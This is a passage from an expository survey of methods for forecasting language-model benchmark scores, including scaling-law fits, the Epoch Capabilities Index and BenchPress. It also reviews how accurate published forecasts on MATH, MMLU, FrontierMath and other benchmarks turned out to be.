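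More recent models have similar difficulties on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models did worse than smaller ones. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, smaller Llama models scored 48–68% and larger ones 41–54%, though the size of this gap is partly due to selecting problems on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models use more computation to answer, so forecasters cannot assume that longer reasoning will always help.

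### Fitting a curve to a single task

The PaLM scores that Vance collected include three tasks with such different trends that a single curve could fit at most one of them. One commenter observed that scores on a task about social bias were already close to their maximum at 8 billion parameters, while scores on one about describing lines of code were just starting to climb. Scores on a debugging task appeared to jump between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then level off far below 100%.

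Fitting a separate logistic curve to each task is also difficult. The number of answer options may give the curve's floor, but its ceiling, slope and starting point are unknown, and PaLM had only three published sizes. A logistic curve can often pass through all three points exactly, which leaves no result to check it against. For the 45 tasks on which every model scored near chance, even perfectly measured scores would not have shown when improvement would begin.

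## Can scores on some language tasks predict scores on others?

Many language tasks have too few results to fit a curve to each one. But if models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, a forecaster can pool the results. A few underlying factors, such as general ability and programming skill, might account for most of the differences between models on hundreds of tasks. The forecaster could then forecast those factors instead of each task.

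Researchers tried this before large language models became common. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Mengzhou Xia and colleagues presented NLPerf, a method that learns from records of past experiments to predict the scores of ones not yet run. They tested it on nine tasks, most involving more than one language, using inputs such as the amount of training data and the similarity of the languages. They also showed how to pick a small set of experiments from which to estimate the rest. The approach became more widely useful with large language models because one model can attempt hundreds of tasks without separate training for each.

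### Filling gaps in a table of results

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* applies the idea to BIG-bench, the collection of more than 200 varied tasks. The researchers gathered 56,143 results for 51 models from six families on 313 subtasks. Each result includes the model's family and number of parameters, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score. They hid some of the scores and trained several kinds of predictor on the rest.

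The simplest predictor starts with the average of all scores and adds one adjustment for the model and another for the subtask. This would work perfectly if a stronger model were better by the same amount on every subtask. It explained 71% of the variation in the hidden scores (R-squared 0.71). A small neural network, which can learn that particular models are better at particular subtasks, explained 95%, with a root-mean-square error of 5 points.

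That test was easy because the researchers had hidden scores at random. The network was often given a model's scores with one and three worked examples and had to predict the model's score with two. The table shows the results of hiding larger blocks of scores.

| Hidden results | R-squared, simple sum | R-squared, network | Network's average correlation within a subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single results at random | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
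| Every result for one model on one subtask | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Every result for one family on one subtask | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Several families on a large group of subtasks | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

In the last test, the network had seen the hidden families on other subtasks and the hidden subtasks with other families, but never those families on those subtasks. This resembles running a new model on part of a benchmark and estimating the rest. Much of the R-squared of 0.86 comes from knowing which subtasks are easy. Within a single subtask, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only 0.62, which is the more relevant figure for forecasting how models will differ on one task.

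Forecasting is harder than filling gaps because the next model is often larger than any in the table. When the researchers hid every result for the largest PaLM model, the R-squared fell to 0.15 and the root-mean-square error rose to 27 points. For the largest GPT-3 model, the figures were 0.70 and 13 points. A predictor can fill a gap in the middle of the table using results from both smaller and larger models, but for the largest model it has only results from smaller ones. A flexible predictor can fit those results well and still make badly wrong predictions for a larger model. Using a tenth of the largest PaLM's results just to tune the predictor raised the R-squared to 0.57, but someone forecasting a future model would not have those results.

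How well the network predicts emergent abilities also depends on which results are hidden. With single results hidden at random, it had an R-squared of 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent and 0.95 on the others. Modified arithmetic, where scores jump sharply, was among the five most predictable tasks. The researchers suspect that the network's training data already included the jump, from other models or other prompts. When the network predicted a whole model family's results on a subtask, some of its worst errors were predictions of jumps that did not occur.

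### Observational scaling laws

A more structured approach is to assume a particular relationship between compute, general abilities and task scores, and extend it to stronger models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They call their scaling laws observational because they used published models instead of training new ones.

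They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and tests of mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. They therefore summarised each model's results as a list of three numbers, S.

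The next step relates these numbers to training compute, separately for each family:

S = θ × log C + ν.

Here C is the model's training compute, θ is how much its family gains from more compute, and ν is the family's starting level. Families differ because some have better training data or methods. For the first component, the linear fit had an R-squared above 0.9 within each family.

The last step maps the three numbers to accuracy on a target task through a logistic curve:

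Accuracy = 1 − h / (1 + e^(w·S + a)).

The weights w determine how much each component matters for the task, a sets the task's difficulty, and 1 − h is the lowest possible score. Ruan and colleagues allowed h to vary between 0.8 and 1, and the fitted value was usually 1. Unlike θ and ν, these constants are the same for every family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all the models at once.

A made-up example with a single component shows why this helps. Suppose accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 1.5S)), so models with S equal to 1, 2 and 3 score 18%, 50% and 82%. In family A, each tenfold increase in compute raises S by 1. Family B gains at the same rate, but its S is half a unit higher at the same compute. If a family A model scores 50%, a family B model trained with the same compute scores 68%. The two families follow different curves when accuracy is plotted against compute, so a forecaster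 who mixes them sees mostly scatter, but they follow the same curve when accuracy is plotted against S. Family A would need about three times as much compute (10^0.5) to match family B.

### Tests on stronger models

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. The targets included four BIG-bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual compute cutoff left many nearly perfect models in the fitting data, so Ruan and colleagues lowered it to a quarter of its value and dropped a mathematics benchmark from the inputs. On all four tasks, the components predicted the stronger models'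 scores well, and much better than training compute did. Fitting the curves to models that scored only slightly better than chance was often enough to predict where scores would rise.

They also predicted scores on two benchmarks in which a model works as an agent over many rounds. Programming scores had a large weight in both sets of predictions. They held out the best 10% of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest. That is encouraging, but three held-out results are too few to establish how large the errors usually are.

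Ruan and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a prompting method can be predicted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they fitted one curve to scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts, which get the model to write out its reasoning. Both curves, when fitted to weak models, predicted the scores of strong ones, and the gap between the curves widened as models improved. Sampling five chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised scores further, but this extra gain grew much less with scale.

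Publishing a curve before the results exist is the best protection against choosing one that happens to fit. Ruan and colleagues published theirs in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since then, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the curves accurately predicted the new models' scores on the emergent tasks.

These forecasts, however, depend on the new models' scores on the standard benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues needed to calculate S. Forecasting the performance of a model that does not exist yet would require predicting S from compute, but θ and ν are unknown for a new model family. The method therefore works best for predicting results on an expensive or difficult test from cheap ones. It doesn't need many models, since 12 well-chosen ones gave curves close to those from all 47.

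### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues needed nearly complete results on the same eight benchmarks. Over several years this becomes impossible, because old benchmarks saturate and researchers stop running them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, handles this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that

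score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability (C stood for compute above), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Psychologists use the same kind of formula to compare people who have taken different exams. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

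The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, which puts GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 50% more capable than one at 100.

This combined scale gives a longer and smoother record than any one benchmark. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. A forecaster could extend this trend, but converting it into a score on a particular benchmark requires that benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but their slopes are 0.2 and 0.05. A year's rise in capability from 150 to 165 would take the score on the first from 50% to 95%, and on the second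 from 50% to only 68%.

The index provides neither number for a benchmark on which no model has been tested. It also gives each model a single capability value, so two models with equal values should get equal scores on every benchmark, but real models have different strengths and weaknesses. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* cites an analysis of Epoch AI's data by Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern that depended on which company made the model.

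### BenchPress

BenchPress, the method that *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes, allows for such differences and can work with a table that is mostly empty. Its main table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. It contains 2,604 published scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. BenchPress converts percentage scores to logits and rescales each benchmark to have the same mean and spread. It then predicts the rescaled score x of model m on benchmark b as

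x = μ + r_m + c_b + u_m1 × v_b1 + u_m2 × v_b2.

The first three terms are the overall average and adjustments for the model and the benchmark, as in the simple predictor for BIG-bench. The two products allow a model to do better on some benchmarks than its average suggests. Each u describes the model and each v the benchmark. BenchPress alternates between solving for the u's and the v's, holding the other set fixed, and penalizes large values to avoid fitting noise. Finally, it converts the predictions back to ordinary scores.

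The researchers chose two factors because using more made predictions of hidden scores worse. As further evidence, they found that two factors always explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table they checked that had no missing scores. This second finding is weaker than it looks because one of these parts had 13 benchmarks but only six models. After subtracting each benchmark's average, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors are bound to explain much of the variation.

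The strongest factor is close to general ability, and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The second factor contrasts coding and long-document tasks with competition mathematics and web search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on the second factor, so that factor describes a kind of specialisation rather than overall strength.

These strong common factors are compatible with Vance's finding that a task's last gain does not predict its next one, because the two results concern different comparisons. BenchPress's models range from one with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and a much stronger model will be better at nearly everything. Suppose each logit score is the sum of the model's ability, the task's easiness and a random part, and that ability varies between models with ten times the variance of the random part. Any two tasks then have a correlation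 of 10/11, or 0.91, across models. But every task has the same expected gain from one model to the next, so the tasks that gained most last time are no more likely to gain most next time. A forecaster can therefore use common factors to estimate roughly how good a model is without being able to predict which tasks will improve fastest.

When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress's median error was 4.6 points. A more realistic test used 27 recent models, each with more than 20 published scores. BenchPress learned only from models released before the one being tested, then used a few of that model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

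Part of this improvement is automatic, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and five are known, the median of all 25 errors is only the eighth smallest of the 20 errors on predicted scores. With ten known, it is the third smallest of 15. The typical error on the scores that BenchPress had to predict must therefore be larger than these figures, especially the last. A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and the researchers note a few large ones.

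Even so, the predictions are good enough for some purposes, such as ranking models. When two models differed by at least 5 points on a benchmark, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. A related method outside language, Atari-5, estimates a system's median score on all 57 Atari games from five of them.

The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned in training what the benchmarks tested, or had memorized some published scores.

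### Predicting scores from a written description

BenchPress needs some existing results on the target benchmark. For a task that nobody has run, a forecaster may have only a description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* tests how well scores can be predicted from such descriptions, using 2,290 results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. A language model described each task and the researchers' testing method, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. Another model then predicted the score.

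GPT-5's predictions were off by nearly 15 points on average. Looking for past tasks with similar descriptions gave an error of 21.2 points on results from 2025, hardly better than always guessing the average. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions and were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same items. This small pilot suggests that the task is also difficult for people who work in the field.

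GPT-5 might have remembered published results, so the researchers also had it predict 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. Memory therefore can't explain most of its success.

The descriptions were more useful for comparing variants of a task. GPT-5 did clearly better than chance at ranking parts of the same benchmark by difficulty, particularly when the true scores were far apart. These rankings could help a researcher decide which version of a test to build, even if the predicted scores are too rough for planning.

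The largest prediction errors often came from tasks where the chance level was unclear or where a model had to get several dependent steps right. GPT-5 sometimes predicted scores too close to the chance level and sometimes underestimated how errors accumulate over many steps.

These predictions all concern how two existing models do on new tasks. The method has not been shown to predict how a future model will do on a new task, which would combine uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about the task.

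### Predicting scores in other languages

Giving a model the same task in another language is a smaller change than giving it a new task. A developer may know how a model does on questions in Hindi and want to estimate its score in Nepali. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such predictions, with 1,500 questions about six kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and writing code. Half the questions ask for a score, and the rest ask which model or language does best.

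Mittal and colleagues' system uses GPT-4.1 to break each question into hypotheses, search a limited collection of papers and combine the evidence. It can also write programs that fit regressions using measures of how similar two languages are in grammar, sound and ancestry. The researchers removed some papers from the collection so that the system had to infer the missing results. The table shows its average error in points and how often it correctly identified the best model or language.

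| Evidence available | Error, full system | Error, GPT-4.1 alone | Best option named, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 | 14.5 | 29.3% |
| Same language, other families | 10.3 | 16.0 | 14.7% |
| Similar language, same family | 9.0 | 15.4 | 33.3% |
| Distant language, same family | 11.7 | 19.1 | 13.8% |
| Other languages, other families | 11.9 | 17.7 | 16.6% |
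| Overall | 10.4 | 16.5 | 21.6% |

As expected, results from a similar language were a better guide than results from a distant one. Surprisingly, the error was still 9.4 points when the collection included results for the target language and model family. A family may include several versions of a model, and papers often test the same model in different ways, so some of the error comes from inconsistent records. Better reasoning about languages would not remove that part.

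The errors also varied by task, from 5.1 points for summarisation to 20.0 for mathematics. The error for summarisation may be low only because its scores vary little. Mittal and colleagues compared their system with five others that also use language models, but not with a simple baseline such as the average score for the task, so it is hard to say how much the system improves on such a baseline. On mathematics, GPT-4.1 alone did slightly better than the full system, with an error of 18.2 points.

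The system correctly picked the best model or language only about a fifth of the time. The leading candidates may be only a few points apart, so a forecast that is off by 10 points can easily pick the wrong one.

### Tasks unlike those already measured

Subject matter is a poor guide to which tasks resemble one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found no detectable change in BenchPress's accuracy after removing all other benchmarks in the target's category, such as the other mathematics tests. But removing every benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target increased the errors. A forecaster therefore needs some results on a new task, even one on a familiar subject, to find out which old tasks it resembles.

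A table of scores can also reveal only the factors its benchmarks measure. Most of the known scores in BenchPress's table come from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, so its two factors mainly describe what these tests have in common. Predicting scores on a task that depends on some other ability might require a third factor, and more data on the existing benchmarks would not show how models differ in that ability.

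The factors may also change as models improve. BenchPress predicted the newest third of its models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. Each task's factor weights may therefore need updating with every generation of models, which limits forecasts several years ahead.

Results on other tasks also don't show when models will begin to improve on a task that all of them fail. All models failed ARC-AGI-3 when it was released. The leading models' scores on dozens of other benchmarks could show which of them were generally stronger, but not how much stronger a model had to be to solve ARC-AGI-3's games.

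## How accurate have published forecasts of language benchmarks been?

Forecasts published before the results are known are a stricter test than back-tests. Forecasters have made some for language benchmarks since 2021, mostly on the websites Metaculus, which combines volunteers' predictions, and Hypermind, which pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Forecasters on both sites give a probability distribution instead of a single number, so one can check how far the median was from the outcome and whether the outcome fell within the range they considered likely.

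### Perplexity on WikiText-103

One of the most accurate forecasts concerned WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that researchers use to measure how well models predict text. In a Metaculus question from February 2021, 26 forecasters predicted what the record perplexity would be two years later among models trained without extra data. Their combined forecast was 15.5, and the result was 14.8.

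The record barely moved over the two years, so an error of 5% is less impressive than it looks. In 2019 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues had already reached 15.8 without extra data, so a forecast of no change would have missed by at most 1.0, compared with the forecasters' 0.7. The ban on extra data probably helped to keep the record steady, since more data is one of the main ways to lower perplexity. Because of the ban, the result also cannot settle whether Barnett's extrapolation for the same benchmark was accurate, since he included models with extra data.

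### MATH and MMLU in 2022

The best-known forecasting failure comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up on Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Two were language benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MATH consists of high-school mathematics contest problems that require a written answer. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

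For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual records were 50.3% and 68%, both far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, notes that the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They did better on the two vision benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images, but they had given both outcomes a reasonable probability.

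The same forecasters had predicted that the MATH record would pass 50% by June 2025, but it passed that mark three years early. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

Google released Minerva's 50.3% result on MATH the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. When a record rises in one large jump, the error at a fixed date depends mainly on whether the jump comes before or after the deadline. A sensible forecast distribution in that situation has two peaks, one near the current record and a broad one much higher up, but Hypermind's interface did not let forecasters draw arbitrary shapes like this.

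### The task, the time span and the method

The WikiText-103 perplexity forecast was made almost two years ahead and the MATH forecast less than one year ahead, so the time span cannot explain why the WikiText-103 forecast was much more accurate.

Some of the overconfidence came from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions, said he would have put more probability on high scores if the site had let him. He thought there was a 40% chance this would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

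Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, about $2,500 to predict the highest MATH score as of 2026. They used different software that let them draw any distribution. Their forecast gave about a 75% chance that the highest score would still be below 50.3% four years later.

MATH was hard to forecast, which accounts for much of the error. It was only a few months old, and researchers had tried few models on it. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and expected that much better scores would require new methods. Anyone who extrapolated from size alone would have predicted little progress. But Google trained its Minerva model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took its most common answer across many attempts.

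A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. Knowing this in 2021 would have justified a much wider forecast range, though hardly a median of 50%. The commenter admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

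The raw errors also exaggerate the contrast, because perplexity could change much less. The MMLU forecast missed by 11 points, but the record had risen by 24, so the error was 45% of the error from predicting no change. The figure for WikiText-103 was at least 70%, so the MMLU forecast was the better of the two by this measure. The MATH forecast was the worst, at 87%.

### The second round

The forecasts for June 2023 allow a cleaner comparison of methods because several groups answered the same questions at about the same time. Steinhardt published his forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with the others in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MMLU record was 86.4%. The Metaculus crowd had predicted about 83%, while Hypermind's median was only 72.5% and the result was far outside its range. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning. The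 task and deadline were the same, so the difference must come from the forecasters or their methods.

A simple calculation would have helped the forecasters. In 2022 the best model on MMLU overall was weaker than Minerva in scientific subjects. Steinhardt estimated that a model combining the strengths of both would score 74.2%, above Hypermind's median, without any new ideas. A participant in the contest thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed and that seeing the current scores may have lowered their forecasts.

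Hypermind forecast the MATH result well. Its median in mid-July was about 64%, and the result of 69.6% was within its range. Metaculus predicted 74%.

Steinhardt combined a trend with a list of possible improvements. Extending the MATH record at its past rate of 2.9 points a month would have given 85%. But he expected progress to slow after such a large jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He also listed changes that might raise the score, such as better prompts and more training on mathematics, and found it easy to imagine them adding 14 points in total.

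The actual gain was 19 points, from an OpenAI model based on GPT-4. Steinhardt attributed about 8 of these points to training on the model's own correct solutions and most of the rest to a larger and better-trained model. This breakdown is partly guesswork, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4. He had overlooked that the next model would probably learn from more data and might have less training on mathematics than Minerva, two mistakes that partly cancelled out.

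The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. That is encouraging, but two results cannot establish that a forecaster is well calibrated. A forecaster whose ranges are much too wide would also see most results land near the middle of them.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 of 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

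| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. A single outcome with a probability of 9% would be unremarkable. Multiplying the probabilities of all four outcomes gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. This calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent, but all four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so the evidence of bias is much weaker than these figures imply.

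Some of the superforecasters' early error came from missing recent news. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%. Steinhardt points out that they had not anticipated Minerva, which raised the record to 50% around the time those forecasts were due. The experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. Their final median for 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He attributed the difference to his practice in calibration, since beginners usually make their ranges too narrow.

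Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did not beat either a forecast of no change or a simple continuation of the trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

These comparisons mostly concern other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions, unlike the one about the MATH record, were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The participants were not cautious about technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

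### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts have sometimes been too high. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict several benchmark records for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%.

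Some respondents had argued that SWE-bench scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and that companies were working hard to raise them. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and could not fully explain why the median forecast was wrong. But in its own tests, all models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so for that forecast to be right, one model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined.

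The largest error was an underestimate. On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity contests, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could help attackers. Published scores depend on what companies choose to report as well as on what their models can do, and these respondents misjudged what companies would report.

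The close forecast for FrontierMath also deserves some caution. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, but the AI Digest did not update the reference scores it showed respondents until several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents may therefore have based their forecasts on a much lower score than others did. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group is less likely to underestimate progress, though respondents who expected this to happen later forecast about as accurately.

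At least one forecast for 2026 also looked too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January, the article's author had predicted the length of software tasks that models would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year.

### Bias, calibration and simple baselines

The table lists the forecasts that have a median and a known result. The sixth column gives each forecast's error as a percentage of the error from predicting no change, so lower is better, and 100% means the forecast was no more accurate than predicting no change.

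| Benchmark and target date | Forecasters | Record at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to no change | Outcome in the likely range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 perplexity, February 2023 | Metaculus, early 2021 | At most 15.8 | 15.5 | 14.8 | At least 70% | No range given |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 87% | No, far above |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 45% | No, far above |
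| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 50.3% | 74% | 69.6% | 23% | Yes |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, summer 2022 | 50.3% | 64% | 69.6% | 29% | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 68% | 83% | 86.4% | 18% | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, summer 2022 | 68% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 76% | No, far above |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% | No range given |
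| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% | No range given |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% | No range given |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% | No range given |

Nine of the eleven forecasts underestimated progress, although the miss on FrontierMath was trivial. Several share a benchmark or a year, so the forecasts are not independent. Earlier forecasts may have overestimated progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this. Adding a few points to every forecast would therefore be a poor remedy, and would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

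All eleven forecasts beat the weak baseline of assuming no change, but extrapolating the trend is a harder baseline to beat. For MATH in 2023, extrapolating the trend missed by 15 points and Metaculus missed by about 4, because people correctly expected progress to slow after Minerva. For MMLU, the record among models given only a few examples had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, which implies about 82% for June 2023. That was 4 points too low, hardly worse than the crowd's forecast. Human judgement was most useful when something unusual had just happened to the trend.

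There are too few results to say much about calibration. Hypermind's ranges were too narrow in three of the four cases shown, while both 2023 results fell within Metaculus's ranges. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and adds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Annual questions about such a benchmark yield only one or two useful results before there is little left to predict.

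### Language models as forecasters of training runs

Language models can also make forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 682 public training runs. The models were given the first fifth of a run, together with its settings, a description and parts of its code, and had to predict the curve at eight later points. The curves showed either loss or, in reinforcement learning, reward.

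The researchers compared each forecast with one that repeats the last observed value. For each run they divided the forecaster's average error by the error of this baseline, then took the geometric mean R of these ratios over the runs. (They averaged within groups of similar runs first, so that large groups would not dominate.) The skill score is

S = 1 − R.

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that does no better than the baseline of repeating the last value has a skill of 0. A skill of 0.66 means the typical error is about a third of the baseline's.

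| What the forecaster predicts | Best language model | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining, when a model first learns from text | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Loss in fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that users posted online, often with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single AI research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Median final score of several agents on the same task | 0.34 | 0.33 |

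The comparison method is a program that extrapolates curves without using any information about the experiment in the first five rows, and a simple statistical baseline in the last. The language models had only a small advantage on smooth loss curves, because the early part of the curve is enough to predict most of the rest. Their advantage was much larger on noisy rewards, where about a third of the best model's lead came from reading the description and code.

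The curves of research agents are the closest case to benchmark records. Each curve shows the agent's best score so far, so it stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. For a single agent's curve, no forecaster clearly beat simply predicting that the score would stay at its last value. The language models kept predicting improvements that did not happen, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the task and settings raised its error by 27%. When given the early curves of all agents on a task, the models could forecast the median final score. They could also rank tasks by how much improvement remained, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the predicted and actual order, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline.

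Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs reduced its error in predicting loss by 39%, while giving models programming tools and internet search helped little. The benefit of relevant data fits the human record, in which Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MATH when almost no earlier results existed.

Memorized public results do not fully explain the models' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models themselves, some with a code change that took effect only after the part of the curve the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, two language models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. However, all of these forecasts concerned runs already under way, so none predicted the benchmark score of a model whose training had not started.

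### Forecasts for games

The contests described above did not include game benchmarks, so the closest evidence on games comes from surveys in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence describes one by Katja Grace and colleagues from 2016. The researchers' dates were reasonably accurate overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. When the survey was repeated in mid-2022, respondents expected AI to take years to write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

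Researchers' forecasts for language milestones also changed a great deal between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports that respondents in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, while respondents in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034.

These surveys suggest only that the errors for games and language ran in opposite directions, not that games are easier to forecast. Even that pattern did not always hold, since AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol years earlier than experts like Coulom expected. Forecasting the date of a milestone also differs from forecasting a score on a fixed day, because people can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached, such as whether an essay is good enough. Erdil and Sevilla's eight-week predictions of speedrunning records are more precise,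 but they come from a back-test and concern human players.

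## What data would better forecasts need?

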